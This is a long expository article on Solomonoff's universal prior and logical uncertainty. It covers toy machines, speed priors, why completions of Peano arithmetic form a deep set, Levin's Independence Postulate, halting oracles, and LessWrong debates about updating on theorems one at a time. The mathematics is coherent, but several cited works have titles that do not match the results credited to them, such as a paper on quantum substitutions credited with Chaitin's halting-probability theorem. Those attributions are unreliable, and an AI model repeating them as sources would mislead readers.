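The post's author asked where the theorem's probability entered the calculation. The program's weight, 2^(−L), depends only on its length, so it is the same whether the theorem is true or false. The probability of X given the program is one if the search succeeds and zero if it doesn't. Neither number measures confidence in the theorem. The thread also contains a simpler case, a program that prints X if 1 + 1 = 2 and prints 0 otherwise. It adds its full weight to M(X), and the calculation never uses a probability for "1 + 1 = 2".

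A single fact usually has little effect on the prior. Suppose adding the search makes a program 200 bits longer. The version that prints X straight away then has 2^200 times as much weight, so the search can change M(X) by at most about one part in 10^60. But any universal machine can be chosen, and some give the search program a very short codeword.

### A digit of π inside the toy machine

Changing one rule of the toy machine T from the first section makes the effect large enough to see. T still prints 0s forever if its input begins with 0, and copies the rest of the input if it begins with 11. If the input begins with 10, T now computes the 10^100th decimal digit of π and prints 01 if the digit is 7 and nothing otherwise.

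| | The digit is 7 | The digit is not 7 |
|---|---|---|
| M_T(0) | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| M_T(00) | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| M_T(01) | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| Chance of a 1 after a 0 | 0.3125/0.875 ≈ 0.36 | 0.0625/0.625 = 0.10 |

Normalisation leaves the last row unchanged. T isn't universal, but it would be if, for any input beginning with 11, it passed the rest to a universal machine instead of copying it. M(01) would still be 0.25 higher if the digit is 7 than if it isn't.

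One of the two columns is correct, and nobody knows which. One compromise is to take a weighted average of the two predictions. Someone who gives 7 a probability of 0.1 would get 0.1 × 0.357 + 0.9 × 0.10, or about 0.126. But M doesn't supply the 0.1, so the person has to get it elsewhere.

Even with that number, it isn't obvious how to average. We could average the values of M_T first and then divide, which gives 0.0875/0.65, or about 0.135, but this treats the first bit as evidence about π. T prints a 0 first with probability 0.875 if the digit is 7 and 0.625 if it isn't, so seeing a 0 makes a 7 more likely. That inference is sensible if T really produced the data, but absurd if the data are a weather record and T is only somebody's choice of prior.

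The same rule covers the other two statements. If the input 10 makes T look for a divisor of 91 and print 01 when it finds one, the search succeeds at 7 and M_T(01) is 0.3125. If the input 10 makes T search the theorems of PA for 0 = 1, and PA is consistent, T never prints 01 on that input and M_T(01) is 0.0625. An approximation from below reaches this value once it has found the input 1101 and stays there, but however long the search runs, it never shows that the value is correct.

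### Deciding halting questions from exact values

Conversely, we can use the values of M to answer mathematical questions. Suppose we know M(x) for some string x and want to know whether a program q ever finishes. We write a program p that runs q and prints x if q finishes. Then we approximate M(x) from below as before. Since the total approaches M(x), it eventually falls short by less than 2^(−|p|). If p hasn't printed x by then, it never will, because its weight would push the total above M(x).

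This argument requires p to contribute exactly 2^(−|p|) if it prints x. So p must not read any input beyond its own bits, since otherwise the output could depend on later coin flips and only some continuations of p might print x. Also, no shorter beginning of p may print x, because the total would then already include p's weight. Both conditions hold if p is the codeword of a machine that ignores its input, because the universal machine reads the whole codeword before it starts simulating that machine, and no codeword is the beginning of another.

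The toy machine shows why the shortfall must be strictly smaller than the weight, which is 0.25 for the input 10. If we know that M_T(01) is 0.0625, the approximation has no shortfall once it has found 1101, so we know that the digit isn't 7 without computing any of π. If we know instead that the value is 0.3125, the shortfall at that point is exactly 0.25, and the input 10 must eventually contribute it.

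Finitely many digits of M(x) are enough. The error only has to be below half of 2^(−|p|), which takes roughly 300 decimal places for a 1,000-bit program. The bigger problem is that no program can calculate in advance how long to wait. A program that could do so would be able to decide every halting question without being given M(x), and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide them all.

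Gregory Chaitin used similar reasoning for the *halting probability*, the chance that a universal machine fed with coin flips halts. *Quantum substitutions of Pisot type, their quantum topological entropy* (2008) states his theorem that the first n bits of this number determine whether the machine halts on each input of up to n bits. Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2016) note in *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour* that a program given the halting probability of one universal machine could compute that of any other, so the choice of machine doesn't affect which facts we can recover.

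If we could answer halting questions, we could also find out which sentences PA proves. The LessWrong post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains that we could ask whether a program that lists all PA proofs ever reaches a proof of a given sentence. We could even settle whether PA is consistent by asking whether the program ever reaches a proof of 0 = 1.

These numbers contain mathematical facts in a very compressed form. *Differences of halting probabilities* (2016) reports Chaitin's observation that the probability that a universal machine halts with an output in a given set is algorithmically random if a program can list the set. This means, roughly, that no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n bits of the number. If PA is sound, it can prove the values of only finitely many of the number's bits. If it could prove infinitely many, a program could find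 them by searching through proofs, which is impossible for a random sequence.

One way to repair M is to discard the inputs whose output ends, but this makes the prior depend on harder facts. Leike and Hutter use programs that print another 0 each time a search succeeds and then start the next search. For example, a program could print a 0 for every 7 it finds in π. Under the repaired prior, this program counts only if π contains infinitely many 7s, which no finite run can confirm. The total weight of the remaining inputs is the chance that the machine prints an infinite sequence, which was 0.75 for the original toy machine. For a universal monotone machine, a theorem of Barmpalias and colleagues implies that we couldn't compute this chance even with the answers to all halting questions.

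### Being uncertain about the prior itself

Someone who approximates M is uncertain about the results of computations, and so is logically uncertain about M. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* traces the difficulty to Bayesian updating, which uses the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis. We have to work out what the hypothesis implies to find that probability. For example, in the changed toy machine, the hypothesis that the input began with 10 gives the output 01 a probability of either one or zero, and we have to compute the digit to find out which.

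*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) defends Solomonoff induction as the formal optimum for a predictor with unlimited computing power. Such a predictor would have no doubts about the digit, so the theory does not need to represent them. It also contains no guidance for people who do have such doubts.

Approximating M from below doesn't produce reasonable probabilities at intermediate stages either. At each stage, the approximation includes the full weight of every program that has already printed x and leaves out all the others. Suppose there are ten programs, one for each possible value of the digit, each printing its own string only if the digit has that value. Exactly one will eventually print, but not in any feasible time, so any feasible approximation leaves out all ten. Someone who thought the ten values equally likely would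 instead count a tenth of each program's weight.

### Penalising running time

Slow programs cause these difficulties, so we might try giving them less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a prior, the *speed prior*, in 2002. As he explains in *The New AI*, it rests on the postulate that the strings no method can compute within t steps have a total prior probability at most proportional to 1/t.

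The definition uses a procedure with phases. Phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so each program's time doubles from one phase to the next. A program that prints x in phase i adds 2^(−i) · 2^(−|p|) to the prior of x. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes this as a monkey at a keyboard who has to type a time limit before the program. If the program doesn't finish within the limit, the output is empty.

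Filan, Hutter and Leike show in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that a program p contributes 2^(−2|p|)/t in total, up to a constant factor, where t is the number of steps p takes to print x. They propose a simpler variant, S_Kt, in which p contributes 2^(−|p|)/t.

Unlike M, both speed priors are computable. After k phases, the weight still missing from our estimate of Schmidhuber's prior is at most 2^(−k), so we can stop once the estimate is precise enough. We don't need to know whether the remaining programs ever finish, because they can't add much. For instance, if the input 10 makes T search for a contradiction in PA, and T has found none after t steps, that input can add at most 0.25/t to S_Kt(01).

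Record calculations of π have reached only a few hundred trillion digits, and every known method needs more than 10^100 steps to find the digit in question. The input 10 therefore adds less than 2.5 × 10^(−101) to S_Kt(01) if the digit is 7, and nothing if it isn't. The two columns of the table now agree to about 100 decimal places. This is an improvement for anyone who only wants to predict the next bit, because the unknown digit now has almost no effect on the prediction.

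This still doesn't give the digit a probability, because all the randomness is in the monkey's typing. The chance that the monkey's program prints 01 depends on drawing a high enough time limit, and it is exactly zero if the digit isn't 7. If we treated the contributions as probabilities, each of the ten possible values would get less than 10^(−100), although one of them must be correct.

Similarly, the bound of 0.25/t falls as the search continues at a rate set by the penalty we chose, and the search gives no evidence about which penalty to choose. Schmidhuber's version of the penalty gives about 0.0625/t for the same search, and a penalty of 1/t² would make the bound fall much faster, so we should not read the bound as a probability that PA is inconsistent. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* also finds that, for objects drawn from the speed prior,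 the chance that further search will lead to a shorter description is close to zero, so a mathematician who reasoned this way would expect every unfinished search to fail.

If the data are the digits of π, the speed prior has the opposite problem. Filan and colleagues prove that predictors based on either version make only logarithmically many errors on a sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, such as the digits of π. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first 10^100 digits in 10^110 steps. S_Kt then gives these digits a probability of at least 2^(−1000)/10^110, or about 2^(−1365). By the product argument from the first section, the correct digit gets a probability of one half or less at most 1,365 times. The probability under a source of random digits falls by a factor of ten with every digit, while the speed prior's time penalty grows much more slowly, so the predictions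 do not stay near 0.1.

Speed priors also take a long time to compute. Filan and colleagues' algorithms take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for S_Kt. They also prove that no polynomial-time program can approximate either prior to within a fixed percentage. Their proof adapts the first section's argument that M isn't computable, using a sequence that a fast program can print. So people with limited time are logically uncertain about the speed prior as well.

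More recent work often uses a fixed time limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) defines a finite version of the speed prior with programs of a fixed length. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) studies the output of a random t-bit program that runs within time t and can read a helper string. When the helper string contains the data so far, running such a program can approximately sample the next part of the sequence in polynomial time, for most positions in most data.

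A fixed time limit cannot reflect partial uncertainty about the digit. If we run the changed toy machine with a limit too short to compute the digit, the input 10 adds nothing to the weight of 01. With a limit long enough to compute it, the input adds 0.25 if the digit is 7 and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives 7 a probability of 0.1 would want the input to add 0.025, and no time limit has that effect.

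## Writing the truths of arithmetic as one bit sequence

M assigns probabilities to bit sequences, so the most direct way to get probabilities for sentences of arithmetic is to turn them into bits. We number the sentences as in the first section. A *truth sequence* is a bit sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth sentence counts as true and 0 if it counts as false. Each sentence, such as "91 is composite", then corresponds to the event consisting of all sequences with a 1 at its position.

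### Bits without logic

The probabilities now lie strictly between zero and one. M includes the fair coin as a hypothesis with some fixed weight c, and the coin puts a 1 at any given position half the time. Under M_norm, every position therefore has a probability of at least c/2 of containing a 1 and at least c/2 of containing a 0. This applies to all three of our statements, whether or not anyone can prove them.

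But these are only probabilities that a machine fed with coin flips prints a 1 at a certain place. Nothing in the prior connects the place with what the sentence says. Suppose the first sentence on the list is "91 is composite" and the second is its negation. The toy machine T from the first section, after normalisation, gives:

| First two bits | "91 is composite" | Its negation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
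| 00 | false | false | 0.5625 |
| 01 | false | true | 0.3125 |
| 10 | true | false | 0.0625 |
| 11 | true | true | 0.0625 |

The sentence "91 is composite" gets 0.125 and its negation gets 0.375, so their probabilities add up to 0.5 instead of 1. With probability 0.625, both count as true or both count as false. If we discard those two rows and rescale, "91 is composite" gets 0.0625/0.375, or one in six. This probability is so low only because T prints a lot of 0s. If the two sentences swapped places on the list, the probability would be five in six.

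The obvious remedy is to discard every sequence that violates logic or the axioms. The remaining sequences are those in which the sentences marked true form a completion of PA. Conditioning on the sequence being one of these would amount to choosing a completion at random, which gives coherent probabilities of the kind described in the second section. But conditioning on an event requires dividing by its probability, so that probability must be positive.

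### Negligible and deep sets

No program prints a completion of PA, as the first section explained, but this alone doesn't rule out producing one with coin flips. A fair coin produces an uncomputable sequence with probability one, because there are only countably many computable sequences. By a 1956 theorem of De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro, a randomised program can't print any particular uncomputable sequence with positive probability, so each completion of PA has probability zero. But there are uncountably many completions, so their total probability could still be positive.

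Coin flips can complete some theories even when, as with PA, no program can list a completion. Levin's *Forbidden Information* describes such a theory, for which a program lists pairs of sentences, and choosing one sentence from each pair at random gives a completion with 99% probability.

Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that nothing like this works for PA. A string is *live* if some completion of PA begins with it, and *dead* otherwise. A dead string's verdicts contradict PA, and a search through proofs will find the contradiction. So a program can list all the dead strings, but it can never confirm that a string is live. Let L(n) be the sum of M(x) over all live strings x of length n. This is the probability that the universal machine prints at least n bits and the first n form a live string. L(n) can't increase as n grows.

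Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, distinguish two ways for such a set of sequences to be hard to reach:

- A set is *negligible* if the universal machine has probability zero of printing an infinite sequence that belongs to it. For the completions of PA, this means that L(n) approaches zero.
- A set is *deep* if, in addition, a program can calculate for each k a length f(k) at which L is at most 2^(−k).

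A negligible set need not be deep, because L(n) can approach zero so slowly that no program can compute how large n must be for L(n) to fall below a given level. Jockusch and Soare showed that the completions of PA are negligible. Bienvenu and Porter show that they are also deep, and credit the proof to Levin and to Frank Stephan, whose papers contain it implicitly.

### Why the completions of PA are deep

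The proof replaces the completions with simpler objects, the total extensions of a function u. Given a number z that encodes a program and an input, u runs the program on the input and returns the output if it is 0 or 1. For many values of z, the run never ends and u(z) is undefined. A *total extension* of u is an infinite bit sequence that has the bit u(z) at position z wherever u(z) is defined, and any bit elsewhere.

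A single program can turn every completion of PA into a total extension of u. For position z, it looks up whether the completion makes the sentence "the run of u on z ends with output 1" true. If u(z) is 1, PA proves this sentence, because a record of the run serves as a proof. If u(z) is 0, PA refutes it. If the run never ends, either value will do. So if a machine had a good chance of printing long beginnings of completions, another machine would have a good chance of printing long beginnings of total extensions. By dominance, M would also give those beginnings a good deal of weight, so it is enough to prove that M does not.

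To prove this, we write a program p whose outputs contradict the strings that M favours. Since u runs every program, the value of u at the position that encodes p and x is p's output on input x. The recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, lets p refer to its own code, so p can calculate which positions of u its outputs determine. The program then works as follows.

1. Cut the positions into consecutive blocks, making the kth block long enough for p to control 2^(k+1) positions in it. Let f(k) be the last position in the block.
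2. For each k, approximate M from below on strings of length f(k). Add up the weight found so far on the strings that agree with every value of u found so far in block k. Wait until this total reaches 2^(−k).
3. Choose a position in the block that p controls and hasn't used yet, and divide these strings into those with a 0 there and those with a 1. At least one group has a weight of 2^(−k−1) or more. Output the opposite bit at this position, so that every string in the heavier group now disagrees with u.
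4. Go back to step 2.

Each round permanently eliminates strings with a total weight of at least 2^(−k−1). All strings of one length together weigh at most 1, so there are at most 2^(k+1) rounds, and p has enough positions for all of them. Eventually p waits forever at step 2, so the remaining strings never again reach a total weight of 2^(−k). The first f(k) bits of every total extension form one of the remaining strings. Since a program can calculate f(k), the total extensions are deep, and so are the completions of PA.

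For k = 1, p controls four positions in the block, and each round eliminates a weight of at least 1/4. Suppose the strings reach a total weight of 0.5, with 0.3 on those that have a 0 at the chosen position and 0.2 on those that have a 1. Then p outputs 1, which permanently eliminates the 0.3. Strings of this length can gain at most 0.5 more weight in total, so the remaining strings can reach 0.5 again only if they gain at least 0.3. If they do, p uses another position.

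The probability falls to zero quite slowly. Levin proves that a randomised program has a chance of at most a constant times 2^(−n) of answering correctly for all inputs z of n bits. There are 2^n such inputs, so the chance of getting N positions right is at most about 1/N. He also gives a method that does nearly as well for any set whose dead strings a program can list. The program guesses the number of live strings of length n to within a factor of two, which takes about n possible guesses. It then strikes out dead strings until no more than the guessed number remain, and picks one of these at random. If the guess was right, more than half of the remaining strings are live. Since the program must also guess the length, it succeeds with probability 1/(n (log n)²), up to a constant factor. The fair coin does far worse, because its chance halves with every further sentence whose negation is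 already on the list.

### What can no longer work

The event that the sequence is a completion of PA has probability zero under M, so conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. Updating on single bits as people prove theorems avoids this problem, since any finite set of correct bits has positive probability.

Conditioning only on logical consistency, without the axioms, is possible but gives a prior that is useless for arithmetic. It is possible because consistency has positive probability. One consistent truth sequence describes a world in which 0 is the only number, so that 0 = 0 + 1, and a program can print this sequence because it can check every sentence in a world with one object. However, the translation into total extensions needs only finitely many axioms of PA, so the same proof shows that consistent truth sequences containing those axioms are negligible. The conjunction of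 those axioms, which are a few elementary facts about addition and multiplication, would therefore have probability zero after conditioning on consistency.

The result also constrains many priors that are not based on short programs. Suppose a program can calculate a coherent assignment P of probabilities to sentences. For each string x, let μ(x) be the probability under P that all the verdicts in x are correct. Because P is coherent, μ is a measure on truth sequences, and it is computable. If P gave all the axioms of PA together a probability of ε, μ would give the live strings of each length a total of at least ε. By dominance, M would give them at least some fixed positive fraction of ε, whatever their length. But L(n) approaches zero, so ε must be zero. No computable coherent assignment can therefore give PA positive probability, so the constructions in a later section that give completions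 of PA all the probability are not computable.

### Does normalisation change the answer?

These results are for M and may not hold for M_norm. M_norm is at least as large as M on every string, so a small upper bound on M doesn't imply a small upper bound on M_norm. The proof doesn't carry over either, because it relies on approximating M from below. Estimates of M_norm can fall as well as rise, so p might use up its positions on weight that later disappears.

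Normalisation can even raise the probability of the completions from zero to at least one half. It does so for a semimeasure ν that assigns 1 to the empty string and is built up as follows. For a string x of length n − 1, x0 and x1 each start with a fraction 2^(−n−1) of ν(x), and a search begins for a proof that one of them is dead. The first proof found raises the other string's fraction to 1 − 2^(−n−1).

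A program can approximate ν from below, so M dominates it. ν gives the completions of PA probability zero, because it keeps only a small part of its weight wherever both continuations of a string are live. Normalisation restores this weight and gives each continuation one half. If only one continuation of a live string is live, the dead one gets only 2^(−n−1). The chances of moving from a live string to a dead one therefore add up to at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is one half. So the normalised version of ν produces a completion of PA with probability at least one half.

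This doesn't show whether M_norm gives the completions a positive probability, because ν is not universal. The theorem about M doesn't show it either, so settling it would take a separate proof. The other repair from the first section, which discards all inputs whose output ends, gives the completions probability zero. Bienvenu and Porter's definition of a negligible set counts only inputs that print infinite sequences, so the probability is zero before rescaling, and rescaling doesn't change that.

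### Levin's answer to Gödel

The theorem might seem irrelevant to mathematicians, since nobody chooses axioms by tossing coins. Kurt Gödel believed that mathematicians would continue to find new axioms evident by reflecting on the meaning of the basic concepts, and that no machine could imitate this. He thought it possible that "every clearly posed mathematical yes-or-no question is solvable in this way". His incompleteness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to axioms that a program can list.

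Levin tries to close this gap with a stronger theorem. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x. The *mutual information* of two strings a and b is K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b), the number of bits we save by describing them together. Levin proves that any total extension of u to all n-bit inputs shares nearly n bits of information with roughly the first n bits of the halting probability from the previous section. Bienvenu and Porter extend this result to every member of every deep set, with an error that grows only like log n.

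A total extension can share information with the halting probability without allowing a program to calculate that probability. Andrei Muchnik pointed out that no uncomputable sequence can be computed from every total extension, and the halting probability is uncomputable. Levin explains that the program would also need the complexity of the extension's answers, and this number can take about n bits to write down.

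The theorem matters because mutual information obeys conservation laws. No computation can increase the information a string has about a fixed target by more than a constant, and a random string has k bits of information about the target with probability about 2^(−k). This gives another proof that a randomised program covers all n-bit inputs with probability roughly 2^(−n).

Levin then proposes the *Independence Postulate*. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and k bits of instructions are enough to find a sequence Y in the physical world. Then X and Y share fewer than n + k + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. Defining the first m bits of the halting probability takes only about log m bits. For every m, a physical completion of PA with a k-bit address would share about m bits of information with those first m bits, which exceeds the postulate's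 limit when m is large. The postulate therefore rules out such a completion, whether people found it by calculation, luck or insight.

Levin defends the postulate by arguing that we explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random, and that neither kind can create information about a mathematical target. An unlimited source of such information would have to be an elementary process with no further explanation. Levin accepts that nothing rules this out, and compares the postulate to the impossibility of getting power from uniform heat, which seems a fair description of its status. The argument will not persuade someone who believes that mathematical insight is such an elementary source, but it makes clear what they would have to believe. Bienvenu and Porter leave the question to philosophers.

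The postulate does not prevent mathematicians from being right that PA is consistent, since the answer to any single question is one bit. Even answering all 2^n questions of n bits requires only about n bits of information about the halting probability. But mathematicians could not have a method with a short description that answers every question correctly.

Random axioms are harmless but of little use. In *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, Shen (2011) considers tossing a coin n times and adopting the axiom that no program shorter than n − 1,000 bits prints the result. The axiom is false with probability below 2^(−1000), and for large n PA cannot prove it. More generally, Shen allows any axiom R(r) about a random string r, provided PA proves that R fails for at most a fraction ε of the possible strings.

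Suppose this method proves a particular sentence F, such as the consistency of PA, with probability greater than ε. Then for more than a fraction ε of the strings r, PA proves that R(r) implies F. PA also proves that R can't fail for all of these strings, so it proves F without any random axioms. Since PA can't prove its own consistency, the chance of proving it with coin flips is at most ε. Shen extends the argument to any number of random axioms with a total error of at most ε. Random axioms might still make proofs much shorter, because removing them in this way produces exponentially long proofs.

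Knowing the exact complexity of every string would change this. Shen shows that adding all these values to PA as axioms is equivalent to adding all true sentences of the form "every number has this property" for properties that a program can check, including the sentence that PA is consistent. But no program can compute all these values.

Some algorithmically random sequences let a program compute a completion of PA, but Stephan proved that every such sequence also lets a program answer all halting questions. Coin flips produce such a sequence with probability zero. *Dimensionality and randomness* (Barmpalias and Zhang, 2026) proves the same result for the task of printing a tree with infinitely many branches and no dead ends, in which no string can be compressed by more than a fixed number of bits. It also shows that the method of deep sets doesn't cover this case, so the obstacle isn't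 limited to arithmetic or to that method.

### Giving the machine an oracle

If the universal machine is too weak, we can try giving it a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. Let M^H be the universal prior for machines with this oracle.

With the halting oracle, some completions of PA now have positive weight. One is the completion built in the first section by checking each sentence in turn for consistency. Each check comes down to whether a search for a contradiction ever halts, which the oracle can decide. A program with the oracle can therefore print the completion, and if the program is L bits long, M^H gives every finite prefix of the completion a weight of at least 2^(−L).

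So we can condition M^H on the sequence being a completion of PA. Then "91 is composite" has probability one, and the statement about the digit of π has probability one or zero. If PA is sound, the sentence stating that PA is consistent has a probability strictly between zero and one, because one program can begin by adding that sentence to PA, another by adding its negation, and both have positive weight.

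This prior is coherent, but it has serious faults, including that it is not even limit-computable. The limit-computable functions are exactly those that a machine with a halting oracle can calculate, and by the argument the first section used for M, such a machine can't calculate M^H.

The completions it favours also contain false sentences. If we give every machine in the proof above a halting oracle, the proof shows that M^H assigns probability zero to the set of completions that answer every halting question correctly. So, with probability one, a completion drawn from the conditioned prior contains a sentence stating that some program halts when it actually runs forever. The completion still doesn't contradict PA, because PA can't prove that this program runs forever.

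A second oracle could answer halting questions about programs that use the first, a third could do the same for programs that use the second, and so on. These oracles correspond to the levels of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which classifies sentences by how often they alternate between "for every number" and "there is a number". Each new oracle lets a machine determine the truth of sentences with more alternations.

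But no level covers all of them. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly those numbers that encode true sentences of arithmetic. If a program with one of these oracles could print the truth sequence of the natural numbers, we could turn a description of the program into such a formula. So this sequence is uncomputable at every level. The 1956 theorem about coin flips still holds if we give the machines an oracle, so the prior for each level gives the true sequence probability zero. An oracle for arithmetical truth would solve the problem, but it would already contain all the answers.

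### An alien with a truth machine

Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* presents this as an objection to Solomonoff induction and to any formal replacement for it. Suppose we generalise the prior by counting descriptions in some formal language instead of programs. In one version from the discussion, a description of l symbols, in an alphabet of n symbols, adds n^(−l) to the probability of whatever it describes. An alien then claims to have a device that correctly judges every sentence of this language. By Tarski's theorem, the language cannot describe what such a device would do. The generalised prior therefore assigns the alien's claim probability zero, whereas most people would give it a small positive probability.

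Wei Dai also has a version based on Berry's paradox. For any prior P, the phrase "the first object to which P gives less than some extremely small probability" is a short description of an object, so it seems a good prior should have given that object a higher probability. One commenter objected that the phrase doesn't allow anyone to compute the object. Wei Dai answered that we can't be sure physics is computable, so someone might build a device that finds it. Another commenter thought this would only be a reason to change what we mean by "computable".

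Several commenters defended the original prior. One pointed out that it assigns probabilities to observations, and that every finite list of answers from the device has a positive probability, so we never observe anything the prior had ruled out. The probability of the whole record shrinks as the record grows, but the same happens with coin flips.

Another argument concerns an alien with a halting oracle. A predictor can benefit from the oracle without representing it, by following the rule "if the alien says that a program never halts, expect not to see it halt" and using a fallback method for other programs. A program can implement this rule, so M will learn it if it works. This is a good answer for predictions that we can check by running programs, but it doesn't help with predicting the oracle's own answers, or with sentences whose truth would never show up in any finite observation.

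Others questioned whether the device makes sense, because if it could judge every statement about the universe, someone could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question. Wei Dai replied that the device judges only the sentences of a particular logic, not statements about the universe that contains it. One commenter then argued that the difficulty lies with languages in general and that it seems wrong to blame Solomonoff induction, because no set of formal languages includes one that can define truth for all of them combined. Wei Dai accepted that the problem is wider, but still wanted either a method that gives every such device a positive probability or a principled reason for giving it zero.

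The depth of the completions of PA lets us bound how much worse M predicts because it gives the truth sequence of arithmetic probability zero. Suppose someone gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the device prints this sequence, and updates on its answers in the usual way. If the hypothesis is true, the product of the probabilities this person gives to the successive answers never falls below one in a million. For M, the product is at most 2^(−k) after f(k) answers, so it is below one in a million after f(20) answers, a number that a program can calculate in advance, and it keeps falling towards zero. M would therefore predict the device's answers worse overall than this person would.

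## Updating the prior on theorems as they are proved

We can condition M on one theorem at a time, but not on all the truths of arithmetic at once, because M gives the completions of PA probability zero. The LessWrong user cousin_it proposed conditioning on theorems one at a time in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (2018), but withdrew the main claim after a comment from Vanessa Kosoy.

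### The procedure

A program searches through all PA proofs, shortest first. When it proves sentence number N, we set the Nth bit to 1, and when it refutes the sentence, we set the bit to 0. After each update, we read off the prior's new probabilities for the other bits.

We can update on the bits even though they don't arrive in order. "The seventh bit is 1" is the event that the sequence begins with one of the 64 seven-bit strings ending in 1, so its probability is the sum of their probabilities under M_norm. Under the unnormalised M, this sum would depend on the length of the strings we add up, because M loses probability as strings get longer. Any finite set of bits has a positive probability, as the previous section noted, so we never divide by zero when we update.

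Suppose again that "91 is composite" is the first sentence and its negation is the second, and that the normalised toy machine T gives them probabilities of 0.125 and 0.375. If the search proves the first sentence, its probability becomes one, but the probability of its negation rises from 0.375 to 0.0625/0.125, or 0.5. If the search refutes the negation first, the probability of "91 is composite" falls from 0.125 to 0.0625/0.625, or 0.1. Both updates follow the rules of probability, but each moves the probability of the other sentence in the wrong direction.

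cousin_it expected the universal prior to correct such mistakes by learning from experience. After enough updates, it should notice that a sentence and its negation always have opposite bits, and that B is provable whenever A and "if A then B" are. It would learn these shortcuts so quickly, cousin_it thought, that its probabilities would run far ahead of the proof search. This matters for the digit of π, which the search will never reach in practice. The search will also never set the bit for the consistency of PA, but cousin_it didn't want the method to settle such sentences, calling many of them "basically hallucinations".

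### When matching evidence fails to confirm

Kosoy asked which theorem supported this. The known result, by Lattimore and colleagues, covers bits that a program can calculate from all the bits before them. If a rule makes two future bits equal, the result shows that the prior will predict the later one once it is conditioned on every bit before it. The result doesn't show that the two bits have the same probability beforehand. In cousin_it's procedure, most of the earlier bits are usually still unknown.

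cousin_it had relied on a simpler idea: if a hypothesis starts with positive probability and all the data fit it, its probability should approach one. This is false, as cousin_it then showed with a prior that puts half its weight on each of two hypotheses. Under A, all even-numbered bits are 0 and the odd ones are random. Under B, all odd-numbered bits are 0 and the even ones are random. Now let every bit be 0.

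| Bits seen | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability that all even bits are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 00 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 000 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0000 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The last column equals A's share, because infinitely many random bits have no chance of all being 0. That share moves between 1/2 and 1/3 forever. The predictions don't improve either. Before each even bit, A has a share of 1/3 and B has 2/3, so the probability of a 0 is 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3, however many zeros came before.

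The universal prior avoids this particular problem because it also includes the hypothesis "all bits are 0". If we give that hypothesis 1% and split the rest between A and B, its probability rises to 91% after 20 zeros, and the probability that all even bits are 0 rises to 96%.

Leike and Hutter note in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) that if a computable source generates the data and a hypothesis is true of that source, the hypothesis's probability under M approaches one, but more slowly than any computable rate. This is because, however much data we have, some short programs fit all of it and then break the pattern at an enormous position with a short description, such as 10^(10^100). Leike and Hutter also construct an uncomputable sequence that always obeys a rule, even though the probability M_norm assigns to the rule falls infinitely often.

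cousin_it thought it would be surprising if the universal prior failed as the half-and-half mixture does, but had no proof. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found a failure of a related kind. For some sequences with a 0 in every even position, the predicted chance of a 1 in the next even position tends to zero, but these chances add up to infinity. If we supply the odd bits as they come and multiply the probabilities of a 0 at all future even positions, the product is zero. Errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have the same effect, since the product of the first n factors is 1/(n + 1).

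This product takes the odd bits as given instead of predicting them, so it is not the posterior probability in cousin_it's example. The sequences are also uncomputable, and every computable measure assigns probability zero to the set of them. But the truths of arithmetic are uncomputable too, so we can't dismiss such sequences just for being uncomputable.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) had already addressed learning partial patterns. It represents a pattern such as "all even bits are 0" by the set of all measures that satisfy it, which leaves the odd bits unconstrained. Given a countable list of patterns, the forecasts converge, under certain conditions, to every pattern that the data satisfy. The method uses a market of gamblers instead of Bayesian updating.

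### Earning weight on some bits and spending it on others

Scott Garrabrant added that if Solomonoff induction does learn a partial pattern, it does so because its list of hypotheses is rich, not because of how it combines them. Suppose one program predicts the odd bits well and the even bits badly. A slightly longer program can copy its predictions for the odd bits and correct those for the even bits. The longer program loses less weight on the even bits, so it eventually outweighs the original.

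This protection disappears if we add a hypothesis H from outside the list without adding its corrected versions. Suppose every even bit is 1, the odd bits are uncomputable, and H predicts every odd bit correctly with certainty. H's weight then doubles with each odd bit, relative to a rival that gives each odd bit a probability of one half. After four odd bits, H has gained a factor of 16. It can then give the next even bit a 90% chance of being 0, lose a factor of 10 when the bit turns out to be 1, and still be ahead by a factor of 1.6. H can repeat this forever, so the mixture never learns the even bits.

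cousin_it replied that this seems to be a complaint against Bayesian updating in general. Take any prior P and a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones P considers less likely. Let H know the odd bits but treat the even bits as random, and give P and H half the weight each. On every odd bit, H gains at least a factor of two over P, and on every even bit it loses at most a factor of two. Before each even bit, H therefore has at least twice P's weight, and the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of at most 2/3.

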